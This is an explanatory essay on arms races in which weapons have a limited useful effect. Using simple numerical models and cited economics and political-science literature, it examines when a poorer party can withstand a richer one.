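# Arms races with a limit on useful weapons: can the richest party still dominate?

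## What does it mean for weapons to have a limited useful effect?

An arms race is a competition in which two or more parties, usually states, build up weapons in response to one another. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear missiles during the Cold War. More weapons sometimes don't help, so the richer party won't necessarily win an arms race in the end, even though it can always buy more.

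Suppose a rich country plans to attack a poor one through a mountain pass. The rich country can raise a million soldiers and the poor one a hundred thousand, but the pass only has room for fifty thousand on each side to fight at once. The rich country's other 950,000 soldiers stand in the valley behind and add nothing to the fighting at the front. The poor country has a tenth of the resources but can also put fifty thousand soldiers in the pass.

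The rich country may still be able to win by spending, because its reserves can replace the dead and its money can buy better rifles or a road round the mountain. But it may not do any of this well enough, and a poor neighbour may stay independent for centuries. Much depends on how many soldiers each side can bring to bear, how many attackers it takes to offset one defender, and the size of the pass. If the pass had room for ten million soldiers on each side, neither country could fill it, and the rich country's ten-to-one lead would count in full.

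### What arms achieve, and where it stops

The *effect limit*, written K, is the level of arms beyond which more arms add no military effect. Similarly, once there is no room left behind a stalled car, more people can't help push it. The attacker's limit (K_A) may differ from the defender's (K_D), though in the example of the pass both are fifty thousand soldiers. A party that has reached its effect limit has reached *saturation*. The *production limit*, written R, is the most arms that a party's resources allow it to produce. In the example, this is a million soldiers for the attacker (R_A) and a hundred thousand for the defender (R_D).

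K is an amount of arms, so its meaning depends on the unit used to measure them. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, a paper on how growing military budgets affect attack and defence, note that what a party puts into a conflict can be measured as money, military capability, or the welfare it gives up. A country that has filled the pass with soldiers gains nothing from another soldier, but it may gain something from another dollar if the dollar buys armour. A claim that more weapons do nothing must therefore specify the unit. It must also specify a period of time, because a cap on how many soldiers can fight today does not limit how many can fight over a year.

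Economists describe what arms achieve short of the limit with a *contest success function*, a formula that converts the two sides' arms into a chance of winning or a share of the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, wrote that it also fits lawsuits, election campaigns, strikes and sibling rivalry, because in each the parties exert effort against one another and the result depends on how much each exerts.

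Suppose, for example, that each side's chance of winning a lawsuit equals its share of the total spent on lawyers, which is the simplest version of the formula Hirshleifer discusses. If the defendant spends $100,000, a plaintiff who spends $300,000 has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Spending $600,000 raises that chance to about 86 per cent, and spending $900,000 raises it to 90 per cent. The second $300,000 adds about eleven percentage points and the third about four, so spending has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit adds less than the one before. But another dollar always raises the plaintiff's chance, however much the plaintiff has already spent.

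Now suppose that the case offers only so many documents to read and witnesses to call, and that $300,000 pays for all of them. The plaintiff's chance of winning then stays at 75 per cent, however much more money the plaintiff has. This is an effect limit, and it keeps the plaintiff well short of certain victory. No formula can give a chance above 100 per cent, but that ceiling doesn't protect the weaker side, because an opponent who gets near it is almost certain to win.

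People often confuse diminishing returns with effect limits, but neither implies the other. If the first warship adds one unit of strength to a fleet, the second half a unit, the third a third of a unit and so on, then eleven ships make just over three units and thirty-one make just over four. Each ship adds less than the one before, but a navy with enough money can still reach any total. A limit can also exist without diminishing returns. Garfinkel and Dafoe imagine a defender who builds a wall along its border. An attacker can concentrate on any gap, so a wall along the whole border is worth much more than twice a wall along half of it. Returns rise as the wall nears completion, and the last mile may be worth the most, but after that there is no border left to wall. Armies can show rising returns too. Hirshleifer remarks that a force gains enormously when it grows from a little smaller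 than the enemy's to a little larger.

### Limits of use, of means and of law

When a state stops adding to its arsenal, an observer who only counts weapons cannot tell why. The state may have all the weapons it can use, all it can afford, or all a treaty allows.

The easiest limit to recognise is one set by treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship tonnage of five naval powers and for a time ended the race that had followed the First World War. But a navy that cheated would have had a stronger fleet, so a treaty limit lasts only as long as the parties keep their word or can catch one another breaking it. An effect limit needs no inspections, because a party that has reached it would waste its money by building more.

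It is easy to confuse a production limit with an effect limit. Two small countries might each keep fifty thousand soldiers in a pass, the first because no more will fit and the second because it can't pay for more. If both double their income, the first country's defence of its pass stays the same, while the second can double its garrison if its pass has room. A rich country may assume that a poor country's army is small for lack of money and try to overwhelm it with numbers, when the army is small because the ground is narrow, which limits the invader just as much.

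The two limits also change for different reasons. Economic growth, loans, allies and inventions that make weapons cheaper raise the production limit but leave the effect limit unchanged. The effect limit changes when the terrain, the target or the nature of the weapon changes. If both parties' production limits are below their effect limits, the effect limits don't influence the outcome and so protect neither party.

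The cause of an effect limit depends on the type of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe explain that beyond a certain density on a battlefield, soldiers and vehicles endanger one another, block one another's movement and make enemy artillery more effective. A software program has a finite number of flaws, so an intruder who has found them all gains nothing by searching further. In nuclear war, only a finite number of cities, bases and factories are worth destroying, and once they are ruined, more warheads can only hit them again.

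Each of these limits is less definite than it sounds. Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of crowding is Sword Beach, one of the Normandy landing beaches of 1944, where congestion hampered the Allied troops. Congestion slows an army gradually, so no single number marks the point where another soldier becomes useless. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume a fixed stock of software flaws to keep their model simple, but programmers usually add new ones. A list of nuclear targets grows when the other side builds more missile silos. A sharp K is still the right simplification for a first analysis, but the real limit may be gradual and may change.

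### Attack, defence and domination

Two sides that both face an effect limit may still be unequal, because attack and defence seldom achieve the same for the same investment. The *offence-defence balance* describes how much each achieves for the same investment in a given kind of conflict. If a burglar needs $150 worth of tools to defeat a householder's $50 lock, the balance favours the householder by three to one. The *defensive advantage*, written θ, is the number of units of attack needed to offset one unit of defence, so θ is 3 in this example. Soldiers have long used the same three-to-one ratio as a rule of thumb for the local superiority an attacker needs to break through a defended line.

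The words "in a given kind of conflict" matter because the offence-defence balance depends on the attacker's objective, the form of the fighting and the parties involved. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore prefer to speak of *an* offence-defence balance rather than *the* balance. A country can be nearly impossible to invade and still be very vulnerable to cyberattack, so a limit on useful weapons in mountain warfare would not protect its power grid.

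*Domination* is the ability of one party to defeat every other party, singly or in turn, against their resistance. A chess player dominates her club in this sense if she can beat each of the other members, one at a time. If one member can always hold her to a draw, she doesn't dominate the club, even if she has the highest rating. The definition deliberately leaves out wealth, so a country may own most of the world's weapons and still fail to dominate if they are useless against a neighbour behind a narrow pass. A party that could never face all the others at once might still dominate by defeating them one after another.

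### Where the question comes from

The mathematical study of arms races goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and meteorologist. In his equations, each country arms faster the more weapons its rival has, and more slowly the heavier its own burden of arms. This slowdown comes from fatigue and expense rather than from weapons ceasing to be useful, so it is closer to a production limit than to an effect limit.

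Economists approached the subject differently. In their survey *Economics of Conflict* (2007), Michelle Garfinkel (not the Ben Garfinkel who wrote with Dafoe) and Skaperdas credit Trygve Haavelmo with the first economic model of the choice between producing goods and seizing other people's, in 1954. They say his work had no discernible impact. Gordon Tullock used what later became the standard contest formula to study rent-seeking, the spending by which firms and lobbies compete for a privilege such as a monopoly. Hirshleifer treated rent-seeking and war as cases of the same thing, and was the first to call such formulas "technologies of conflict".

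These formulas treat weapons as inputs, like steel in a car factory, except that each party's inputs work against the other's instead of combining with them. Stergios Skaperdas showed in 1996 that a broad class of the formulas follows from a few axioms. One axiom is that the outcome between any two parties depends only on their own arms and not on any third party's, which is a strong assumption in a world of alliances.

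Another assumption matters more for the question of a limit. Garfinkel and Skaperdas assume that adding guns always raises a party's chance of winning. This is a reasonable starting point, but it rules out an effect limit. The chance may rise ever more slowly, as the plaintiff's did in the lawsuit, but it never stops rising. Studying a point where it does stop requires changing the formula.

Offence-defence theory developed separately, in political science. As Garfinkel and Dafoe recount, Robert Jervis proposed in 1978 that the relative ease of attack has two parts: how effective spending on attack is compared with spending on defence, and how much a party gains by moving first. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, wanted to keep the gain from moving first as a separate concept, and replied to critics who thought the offence-defence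 balance too hard to measure.

Most of this work is about whether easy attack makes war and arms races more likely. Jervis argued that it does, because states then have more reason to fear one another. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a later paper in the same line of research, qualifies this view with a model in which states' welfare falls and then partly recovers as attack gets easier. Who could beat whom in a fight is a narrower question, and one can answer it without settling that dispute.

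The answer depends on how one defines the offence-defence balance. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones gave the example of a state that must invest $3 million to successfully attack a state that has invested $1 million in defence, and he put the balance at 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe pointed out that this assumes the ratio is the same at every level of investment, so that $6 million would be just enough against $2 million. The ratio cannot stay fixed if weapons have a limited useful effect, because beyond some point further investment no longer helps the attacker.

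Glaser and Kaufmann's definition avoids the difficulty. They divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so the ratio can change as the defender deploys more. Garfinkel and Dafoe build on this definition but invert the ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack. In their models of invasion and cyberattack, growing budgets on both sides favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

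A poorer party hopes for a *sufficient defence*, which no attacker can overcome, however much it spends. Some levels of defence may be sufficient because every weapon the attacker could still add lies beyond its effect limit. Glaser and Kaufmann's fraction then has no finite value. Where the fraction is finite, a rich enough attacker can overcome the defence by buying more attack than the defence can offset, which is called *outspending*.

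## When does a limit on useful weapons protect a poorer party from a richer one?

A model with two parties and one battle can distinguish defences that a rich attacker can overcome by spending more from those it can't. The model is only an illustration and leaves out most of what decides real wars, but it shows how effect limits, production limits and the defensive advantage combine, with only a line or two of arithmetic for each result.

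One party attacks and the other defends. Each can put all its resources into arms, they fight once, and the attacker wins when

min(R_A, K_A) > θ × min(R_D, K_D)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets. The attacker fights with the smaller of its production limit, R_A, and its effect limit, K_A. For example, an attacker that can use at most 100 units fights with 100 if it can produce 150, but with 60 if it can produce only 60. R_D and K_D are the same limits for the defender, whose amount is then multiplied by θ, the defensive advantage. The defender wins ties.

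All four limits are measured in the same unit, such as soldiers or tanks, and a unit costs both parties the same. A party with twice the wealth can therefore produce twice the arms.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of invasion contains the same rule. It divides a front into points, sets a maximum useful concentration of force K at each point, and requires the attacker's concentration to exceed θ times the defender's. If the front has only one point, the force that breaks through equals the attacker's usable force minus θ times the defender's usable force, or zero if that is negative. The attacker therefore breaks through exactly when the inequality above holds.

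θ is usually above 1 on land. Troops who advance are easier to hit than troops behind cover, and they are usually further from home. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the second effect the "loss of strength gradient": a party's power falls with distance from its base. *The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict* extends his idea by combining the cost of projecting violence over a distance with economies of scale in producing it.

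### Who can reach the limit

Suppose that both sides have the same effect limit, K, and that θ is at least 1. If the defender can produce K units or more, its defence counts for θK. The attacker can't bring more than K to bear, and θK is at least as large as K, so the defender holds. If the defender can produce fewer than K units, all of them count and its defence is worth θR_D. It then holds if θR_D is at least as large as the attack that counts, min(R_A, K). Dividing by θ gives the condition for safety:

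R_D ≥ min(R_A, K) / θ

A defender that can reach the limit K always meets this condition, so the condition covers both possibilities. Its requirements depend on which parties can reach K.

If K is higher than anything either side can produce, it has no effect. The smaller of R_A and K is then always R_A, so the defender is safe only if θR_D is at least R_A. An attacker that gets rich enough always wins, because each extra unit it buys counts in full.

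If only the richer party can reach the limit K, its largest useful attack is K units, and the defender needs K/θ units to withstand it. This requirement doesn't depend on the attacker's wealth, so a defender with K/θ units is as safe from an attacker that can produce a thousand times K as from one that can produce twice K. A much poorer party can therefore protect itself if it can afford K/θ units, but it loses if it has fewer.

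If both parties can reach the limit K, the attacker brings K units against a defence worth θK and fails, however rich either party becomes. The defender needs only K/θ units to stop the attack, so it can spend the rest of its income on something else.

The two-party model here considers only how many arms a party could produce if it had to. That is the right measure for determining who is able to defeat whom, but a poor guide to what the parties will actually spend on arms. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2024), in *The Attack-and-Defense Conflict with the Gun-and-Butter Dilemma*, study that spending choice in a model where an attacker and a defender each divide a fixed endowment between arms and production.

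When every party can afford a sufficient defence, offensive weapons are a waste for all of them. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, use a different approach to study a similar peace. They treat offensive weapons and fortifications as separate purchases, and ask when nobody buys offensive weapons and everyone's property is fully secure.

### Two to one, at five levels of wealth

If K = 100, θ = 1.5 and the attacker always has twice the defender's resources, a defence of 100/1.5, or about 67 units, is sufficient.

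| Attacker's resources | Defender's resources | Attack that counts | Defence that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 60 | 45 | Defender falls |
| 100 | 50 | 100 | 75 | Defender falls |
| 120 | 60 | 100 | 90 | Defender falls |
| 150 | 75 | 100 | 112.5 | Defender holds |
| 300 | 150 | 100 | 150 | Defender holds |

The attacker is twice as rich as the defender in every row, but the result changes as both grow. At 60 against 30, neither side has reached the limit and the attacker wins by 15. Its lead widens to 25 at 100 against 50, because the attacker adds two units of attack for each unit of defence, which offsets only 1.5. The attacker has then reached its limit, so only the defender's further growth counts. The attacker's lead shrinks to 10 at 120 against 60 and is gone by the time the defender has 67. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

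The ratio of military budgets therefore doesn't show whether the poorer side is safe. In the first two rows, growth helps the richer side, but it stops helping once the attacker has 100 units.

The height of the limit matters just as much. If K were 200 instead of 100, the fourth row would be 150 against 112.5, and the defender would lose. Doubling K doubles the sufficient defence, to about 133 units. If K rises at the same rate as everyone's wealth, the poorer party never reaches it, so a leader in technology may want to raise the limit.

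A large enough θ can protect the defender whatever the value of K. With θ = 3, the defender holds in every row, because θ is greater than the attacker's two-to-one lead in wealth. With θ = 1, the defender needs the full 100 units and holds only in the last row. So an effect limit makes a difference only when the attacker's lead in wealth is greater than θ. If a country has survived next to a neighbour twice as rich, the defensive advantage of its mountains may be the whole explanation, without any limit on how many soldiers fit in them.

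### Whose weapons stop working?

The common limit was a simplifying assumption. Attack and defence often reach their limits at different levels, and then it matters a great deal which limit is lower.

The best defence that money can buy is worth θK_D, since units beyond K_D add nothing. The strongest attack that money can buy is K_A. A sufficient defence therefore exists only if

K_A ≤ θK_D

If this condition holds, the defender needs K_A/θ units to be safe from every attacker. Otherwise, an attacker with enough resources will overcome any level of defence.

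For example, a castle's ramparts might have room for 40 archers (K_D = 40), while 100 attacking archers can shoot at once from the open field in front of it (K_A = 100). Each archer on the ramparts is worth 1.5 in the field, so the best possible defence is worth 60 attacking archers. An attacker with more than 60 archers takes the castle even if the lord hires 4,000 archers, because only 40 can shoot from the ramparts.

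Here the limit on useful weapons works against the defender, even if the defender is richer. A lord who can pay 4,000 archers loses to a rebel who can pay 61. The defender also does worse as both sides grow richer. If each side can afford 50 archers, the castle holds, because 50 attackers face a defence worth 60. If each can afford 80, the castle falls. A limit on useful weapons therefore favours whichever side needs less than its limit to win, which need not be the weaker or more peaceful side.

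If a narrow bridge limits the attackers to 40 at a time, and 100 defenders can fit in an arc around the far end, then K_A is 40 and K_D is 100. With the same θ, about 27 defenders can stop an army of any size that has to cross the bridge, and a village might be able to supply that many.

The lord of the castle can still protect himself in three ways, but hiring more archers isn't one of them. He can build a second tier of ramparts, raising K_D to 67 or more. He can raise the walls until each defender is worth 2.5 attackers, since 40 times 2.5 is 100. Or he can flood part of the field so that no more than 60 attackers have room to shoot. Each of these costs money, so his wealth helps if he spends it on changing K_D, θ or K_A, but the attacker can spend money on changing them too.

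Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model, which covers both invasions and cyberattacks, includes two conditions that together have a similar effect. "Local defense superiority" means that an attack on a point achieves roughly nothing once the defender has covered that point as fully as possible, which at a single point is the inequality K_A ≤ θK_D. "Defensive saturation" means that some level of investment would let the defender cover every point that fully. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. Even a warship with an almost unlimited supply of interceptors would have to keep them from interfering with one another, so its K_D may be too low however much its navy spends.

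A θ below 1 also rules out a sufficient defence if the two sides have the same effect limit. With θ = 0.8 and K = 100, the best defence counts for 80, so any attacker with more than 80 units wins. If two equally rich parties have 100 units each, whichever one attacks wins. The effect limit doesn't protect the poorer party here, but it does allow that party to destroy a richer one.

### Poor countries that survive without an effect limit

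A small state next to a large one may be safe for reasons unrelated to saturation. McGuire (2002), in *Property distribution and configurations of sovereign states*, modelled two countries that know everything about each other's arms, with no uncertainty about outcomes and no limit on useful weapons. In this model, each country can spend whatever it has left after meeting its population's basic needs. A country keeps its independence if conquering it would cost more than the attacker can afford, or more than the country is worth to the attacker.

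Suppose that conquest costs 5 units plus 1.5 for every unit of defence, and that a conquered country is worth twice its yearly surplus. A country with a surplus of 8 can raise the cost of conquest to 17, but it is worth only 16. An attacker with a surplus of 1,000 could easily conquer it but would lose by doing so. A country with a surplus of 20 can raise the cost to 35, but it is worth 40, so a neighbour with a surplus of 40 will attack it, while one with a surplus of 20 can't afford to.

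So the country with 8 loses its safety when it grows to 20, unless its neighbours are too poor to take advantage. McGuire describes this as an incentive to remain poor, and credits the economist Charles Anderton with noticing it. But in the model with an effect limit, more resources never make a defender less safe, because the model has no prize that grows with the defender's wealth.

Being too poor to be worth conquering doesn't protect a country from domination as defined here, because domination depends on what the richer party is able to do. If the country becomes more valuable, perhaps because someone finds oil there, it loses its safety even though its army hasn't changed.

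A poor country should want to know whether its enemy is held back by a shortage of money or by the limit on useful weapons, because borrowing can overcome only the shortage of money. McGuire shows that loans and stockpiles from earlier years make more countries open to conquest, because an attacker can overcome a shortage of cash and repay its lenders out of the loot. In the two-party model, a loan raises R_A but leaves K_A unchanged. Suppose a defender has 60 units and θ = 1.5, so its defence is worth 90. If K is too high to matter, an attacker with 80 units fails, but it wins if it borrows another 20. If K is 100 and the defender has 70 units, worth 105, no loan helps the attacker.

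### What happens when the assumptions fail

In the model, an attack of 100 against a defence worth 112.5 always fails, but real battles are less predictable. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe contest formulas in which a defender with the same arms as its opponent has a fixed chance of winning. If that chance is 60 per cent, θ is 1.5 in the simplest such formula. The defender with 75 units, which was safe in the table, then has only about a 53 per cent chance against an attack of 100. No defence guarantees safety under these formulas, but the limit still caps the attacker's chance in one battle at about 47 per cent, however rich the attacker is.

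That cap protects the defender less if the attacker can try again, because wealth beyond the effect limit can pay for more attempts even though it can't improve any one of them. A defender with a 53 per cent chance of winning each such battle survives four in a row only about 8 per cent of the time.

Repeated attacks can overcome the protection a limit gives the poorer party, even when every outcome is certain. In the example of 150 attackers against 75 defenders, if each side's losses grow in proportion to the force it faces, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the first wave of 100 attackers is wiped out. At 1.5 attackers per defender, it takes about 67 defenders with it. The 8 or so who remain can match only 12.5 attackers, so the attacker's other 50 units break through. If both sides can feed in reserves and neither can produce more, the limit K doesn't affect the result. The outcome of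 the whole campaign depends on how 150 compares with 1.5 times 75, exactly as it would without a limit.

This is probably the most serious weakness of the simple model for land war, but it may not be fatal. A defender can hold indefinitely if it can replace about 67 units before each new wave, or if it loses far fewer soldiers than proportional losses would imply, perhaps because its machine guns stop the attackers before they get close. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that their results survive reinforcements and a more realistic law of losses. They expected the results to survive several rounds of fighting too, but had not explored that in depth.

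The parties also have to know the limits, and K is hard to observe before a war. If the true limit is 100 but the defender believes it is 90, the defender builds 60 units, thinks itself safe and loses. Beliefs don't change the rule for who wins, but they can lead a party that could afford a sufficient defence to build too little. Even a sufficient defence may be attacked, because an attacker that overestimates K_A may start a war it can't win.

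The economist Vesa Kanniainen reaches a related result in a model of a predator and a victim. With full information, exactly one size of army is enough to deter the predator. When the predator can't tell which kind of victim it faces, a victim that cares strongly about future generations may build too large an army, and one that cares less may get by with a smaller one. Some poor states may therefore be safe without a sufficient defence, as long as their bluff works.

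The model also has only one front. If there is a second pass, also with room for 100, a defender with 75 units has to split them. The 37.5 units in each pass are worth about 56, and the attacker can send 100 through either. A sufficient defence now takes about 67 units in each pass, or 133 in all, unless the defender can see the attack coming and move its troops in time. The condition K_A ≤ θK_D still determines whether a sufficient defence exists at each pass, but the total number of units needed grows with the number of passes. France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border, didn't protect the areas beyond its reach in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that cost seems to have been a significant reason why France didn't extend it.

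Surprise also matters, because R_D measures what a defender *can* produce, and production takes time. A country able to field 75 units may have only 40 in the pass when the attack begins. Those 40 are worth 60 attacking units, so an attacker with 100 ready units wins before the rest arrive. The threshold K/θ therefore applies to arms already in place, and a party isn't safe merely because its factories could eventually produce enough to pass it. But the attacker also needs time to assemble its force, and a defender that notices the preparations can use some of that time to bring up more units.

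Finally, the defender's arms have to survive until they can fight. Suppose the attacker opens with an air raid that destroys a fifth of them. The defender with 75 units is left with 60, which are worth 90, and loses. To have the 67 it needs after the raid, it must start with about 83. If the raid destroys half, the defender must start with 133, which is more than K. Weapons beyond the effect limit are then useful as spares for those the defender expects to lose.

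How much this weakens the protection of an effect limit depends on whether the attacker can destroy a larger share of the defender's weapons by spending more. If the raid always destroys half, because the other half is underground, the defender needs twice as many weapons, however rich the attacker is. But if more bombers can destroy a larger share, each purchase raises the number of weapons the defender needs, and the richer party can again outspend the defender.

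## Do diminishing returns protect the poorer party if there is no hard limit?

The two-party model has a sharp effect limit, but the usefulness of extra weapons more often declines gradually. If each extra bomber helps less than the one before but always helps a little, a rich enough attacker may still overcome any defence by outspending it. The poorer party is then protected only if doing so costs more than anyone can pay.

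### What outspending costs

Suppose that the effect of arms grows as their square root, so that a hundred units have ten times the effect of one. Suppose also that the outcome is certain, as in the two-party model, and that θ, the defensive advantage, is 2. If effect grew in proportion to arms, the attacker would need more than twice the defender's arms to win. With square roots, it needs more than four times as many, because doubling the effect takes four times the arms. For example, a defender with 100 units has an effect of 10, which offsets an attacking effect of 20. The attacker needs 400 units to reach that effect, and more than 400 to win.

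Under these conditions, a country is safe from a neighbour three times as rich, though it would lose if effects were proportional to arms. A neighbour five times as rich still wins. Doubling everyone's income changes neither result, because the ratio required to win is the same at every level of arms.

Returns can fall faster than that, for example if the effect of x units is the logarithm of 1 + x. The attacker then needs more than 120 units to overcome 10, and more than 10,200 to overcome 100, so it must outspend the defender by a larger factor as the defender arms. Against an attacker that is always ten times as rich, the defender is safe once it can afford 8 units, much as it would be under a hard limit. But those 8 units are enough only while the attacker is no more than ten times as rich, because an attacker that buys 81 units overcomes them. A rich enough attacker can overcome any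 larger defence too, although some defences may cost more to overcome than any attacker of the day can spend.

### How strongly a lead in arms counts

Battles are seldom certain, so economists usually work with chances. In the *ratio form* of the contest success function, an attacker with x units wins against a defender with y units with probability

p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m, called the *decisiveness* of the conflict, determines how strongly a lead in arms turns into a lead in results. Because p depends only on the ratio of x to y, doubling both sides' arms leaves it unchanged.

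| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of winning with a 10 to 1 lead | Lead needed for a 90% chance | Lead needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64% | 6,561 to 1 | about 96 million to 1 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 81 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |
| 1 | 91% | 9 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| 2 | 99% | 3 to 1 | about 10 to 1 |

At m = 0.25, a party with a tenth of its opponent's arms wins more than a third of the time, and no state could build the lead it would need for near-certainty. This might well deter a cautious government, but not one that is content with a 64 per cent chance or able to make several attempts. To keep its 36 per cent chance, the poorer party must also maintain a tenth of whatever the attacker has. If the attacker's arms grow without limit while the poorer party's stay the same, the poorer party's chance falls towards zero.

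Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a 2005 derivation by Jia in which each side's performance in battle is its arms multiplied by a random factor, and the side with the better performance wins. The lower m is, the more luck affects the result. As m grows without limit, the larger force always wins, a case Hirshleifer identifies with the engineer Frederick Lanchester's classic equations of combat. A low m therefore makes a tenfold lead count for less, and so protects the poorer party, only by making the outcome of each battle more random.

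Diminishing returns alone are little guide to who is safe. If m is 1 or less, each additional unit of arms adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If m is 2, returns rise until a party has about 58 per cent of its opponent's arms, then diminish. A party with ten times its opponent's arms is therefore well into diminishing returns, but it still wins 99 times in 100.

The possibility of a draw doesn't change this. In one formula that Garfinkel and Skaperdas discuss, the chance of a draw is 1/(1 + a + d), where a and d are the effects of the attacker's and the defender's arms. An attack of 3 against a defence of 1 ends in a draw 20 per cent of the time, which helps a defender who only wants to keep what it has. An attack of 30 against the same defence cuts that chance to about 3 per cent.

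### A ceiling on the effect

The result changes if the effect itself has a ceiling. Replace x^m in the ratio form by

K(1 − e^(−x/K))

and do the same for y. If shells land at random on 100 targets, this formula with K = 100 gives roughly how many different targets they hit. A hundred shells hit about 63, three hundred hit about 95, and no number of shells can hit more than 100. K is here the ceiling that the effect approaches. No exact level of arms marks the point where another shell becomes useless, but past 3K less than 5 per cent of the possible effect is left to gain.

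A defender with 100 units has an effect of about 63, and an attacker with unlimited money has an effect of 100. The defender therefore wins about 39 per cent of the time (63/163). An attacker with 300 units already has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and unlimited further spending adds only about one percentage point. Without the ceiling, in the ratio form with m = 1, the attacker would have a 75 per cent chance with 300 units and a 99 per cent chance with 10,000.

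The ceiling helps a defender more the closer the defender can get to it. A defender with 50 units keeps a 28 per cent chance of winning against unlimited spending, but one with 10 units keeps only 9 per cent. A very rich defender can approach a 50 per cent chance but not exceed it unless it has a defensive advantage. If each unit of defensive effect offsets two units of attacking effect, a defender with 100 units wins about 56 per cent of the time.

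A country that has only ever had a small arsenal can observe that returns are falling, but it can't easily tell from this whether there is a ceiling. At 50 units, the bounded curve gives an effect of 39.3 and an unbounded one, 100 × ln(1 + x/100), gives 40.5, a difference too small to detect in any real war. At 10,000 units, they give 100 and 462. The defender with 50 units, facing 10,000, therefore has a 28 per cent chance under the bounded curve but only about 8 per cent under the unbounded one.

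### When the gap matters instead of the ratio

In the ratio form, a side with no arms at all loses everything to an opponent with a single rifle. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because a victor has to find and extract the spoils even if nobody resists. Returns in the ratio form also start to diminish before the two sides are equal, which doesn't fit his remark that a force gains most as it overtakes the enemy. He proposed a *difference form*, also called the logistic form, in which the chance of winning depends on how many more units one side has:

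p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

The number k corresponds to m in the ratio form. Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit an open battlefield where both sides are well informed and their weapons don't lose effectiveness, and the difference form to suit wars with sanctuaries, poor information and tired victors. In support, he cited T. N. Dupuy's study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War, in which the point of steepest gain was close to equal strength. Dupuy attributed the small displacement to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

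Sanctuaries and tired victors sound like good news for the weak, and for a party with few arms they are. At k = 0.04, an unarmed party facing 30 units still has a 23 per cent chance. But equal growth on both sides helps the richer party:

| Richer side's arms | Poorer side's arms | Richer side's chance, difference form (k = 0.04) | Richer side's chance, ratio form (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 77% | 67% |
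| 120 | 60 | 92% | 67% |
| 240 | 120 | 99% | 67% |

The richer side has twice the arms in every row, but its lead grows from 30 units to 120, and in the difference form the chance of winning depends on that lead. If each side had added 180 units instead, making 240 against 210, the richer side's chance would have stayed at 77 per cent. A poorer party that only matches the richer side's percentage growth therefore becomes less likely to win, even though returns to the richer side's arms are diminishing throughout the table.

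A hard limit helps the poorer side most in this case. If only 100 units on each side can fight, 240 against 120 becomes 100 against 100, and the richer side's chance of winning drops from 99 per cent to 50.

The difference form also allows one party to submit without a fight. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and a prize is worth 400 to one party and 100 to the other. The first party spends about 65.8 and gets 93.3 per cent of the prize. The second does best by spending nothing, which leaves it with 6.7 per cent, worth 6.7 to it. If it matched its opponent's 65.8, it would get half the prize, worth 50, and lose nearly 16 overall. If it spent 30, it would get about 19 per cent and lose nearly 11 overall.

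Both parties in this example have enough money and differ only in how much they want the prize, so a rich country might submit to a poor one that cares more. If the prize is worth 100 to both, neither arms, because at equal strength one more unit costs 1 and raises the chance of winning by only one percentage point, a gain worth no more than the cost. Under the ratio form, neither outcome can last, whether one side submits or both stay unarmed. A token force wins the whole prize against an unarmed opponent, and the opponent then gains by arming in response.

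### Why the poorer side may fight harder

The richer party often has better uses for its money than arms. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) used this to explain why poorer combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. A poor party has little production to give up and a rich neighbour's wealth to gain, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. He had in mind cases such as the Vietnam War and the nomadic tribes that preyed on wealthy cities.

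Caruso sets out the underlying model for m = 1 in *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict*. Each side divides its resources between guns and butter. All the butter goes into a common pot, and each side takes a share equal to its share of the guns. If both sides choose well, each buys guns worth a quarter of their combined resources. With 200 units of resources on one side and 100 on the other, each buys 75 guns. The richer side produces 125 units of butter and the poorer side 25, and they split the 150 equally, so both end up with the same income even though one started with twice the resources.

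The two sides end up with equal incomes until one is three times as rich as the other. Beyond that, the poorer side can't afford to spend a quarter of their combined wealth on guns, so it spends everything it has on them. Caruso distinguishes a strong form of the paradox, in which incomes end up equal, from a weak form, in which they end up less unequal than wealth. If the richer side has 1,000 and the poorer side 100, the richer side buys about 232 guns and ends up with about 2.3 times the poorer side's income.

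The same calculation for other values of m gives equal incomes up to a wealth ratio of (2 + m)/m. This limit falls as m rises, so the paradox holds over a smaller range of wealth ratios when conflict is more decisive.

| Decisiveness (m) | Largest wealth ratio that still gives equal incomes | Income ratio when wealth is 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
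| 2 | 2 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.5 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

At m = 4, the richer side's lead in income is larger than its lead in wealth, so it moves further ahead. This fits Hirshleifer's qualification that the richer side gains on the poorer side only when conflict is decisive enough.

"Improving one's position" is also relative, and the poorer side can still end up with less than it started with. In the first example it starts with 100 units and ends with 75, catching up with its rival because the rival loses more. The poorer side ends up with more than it would have had in a secure peace only when its rival is more than three times as rich, again with m = 1. In the example of 1,000 against 100, it ends up with about 232.

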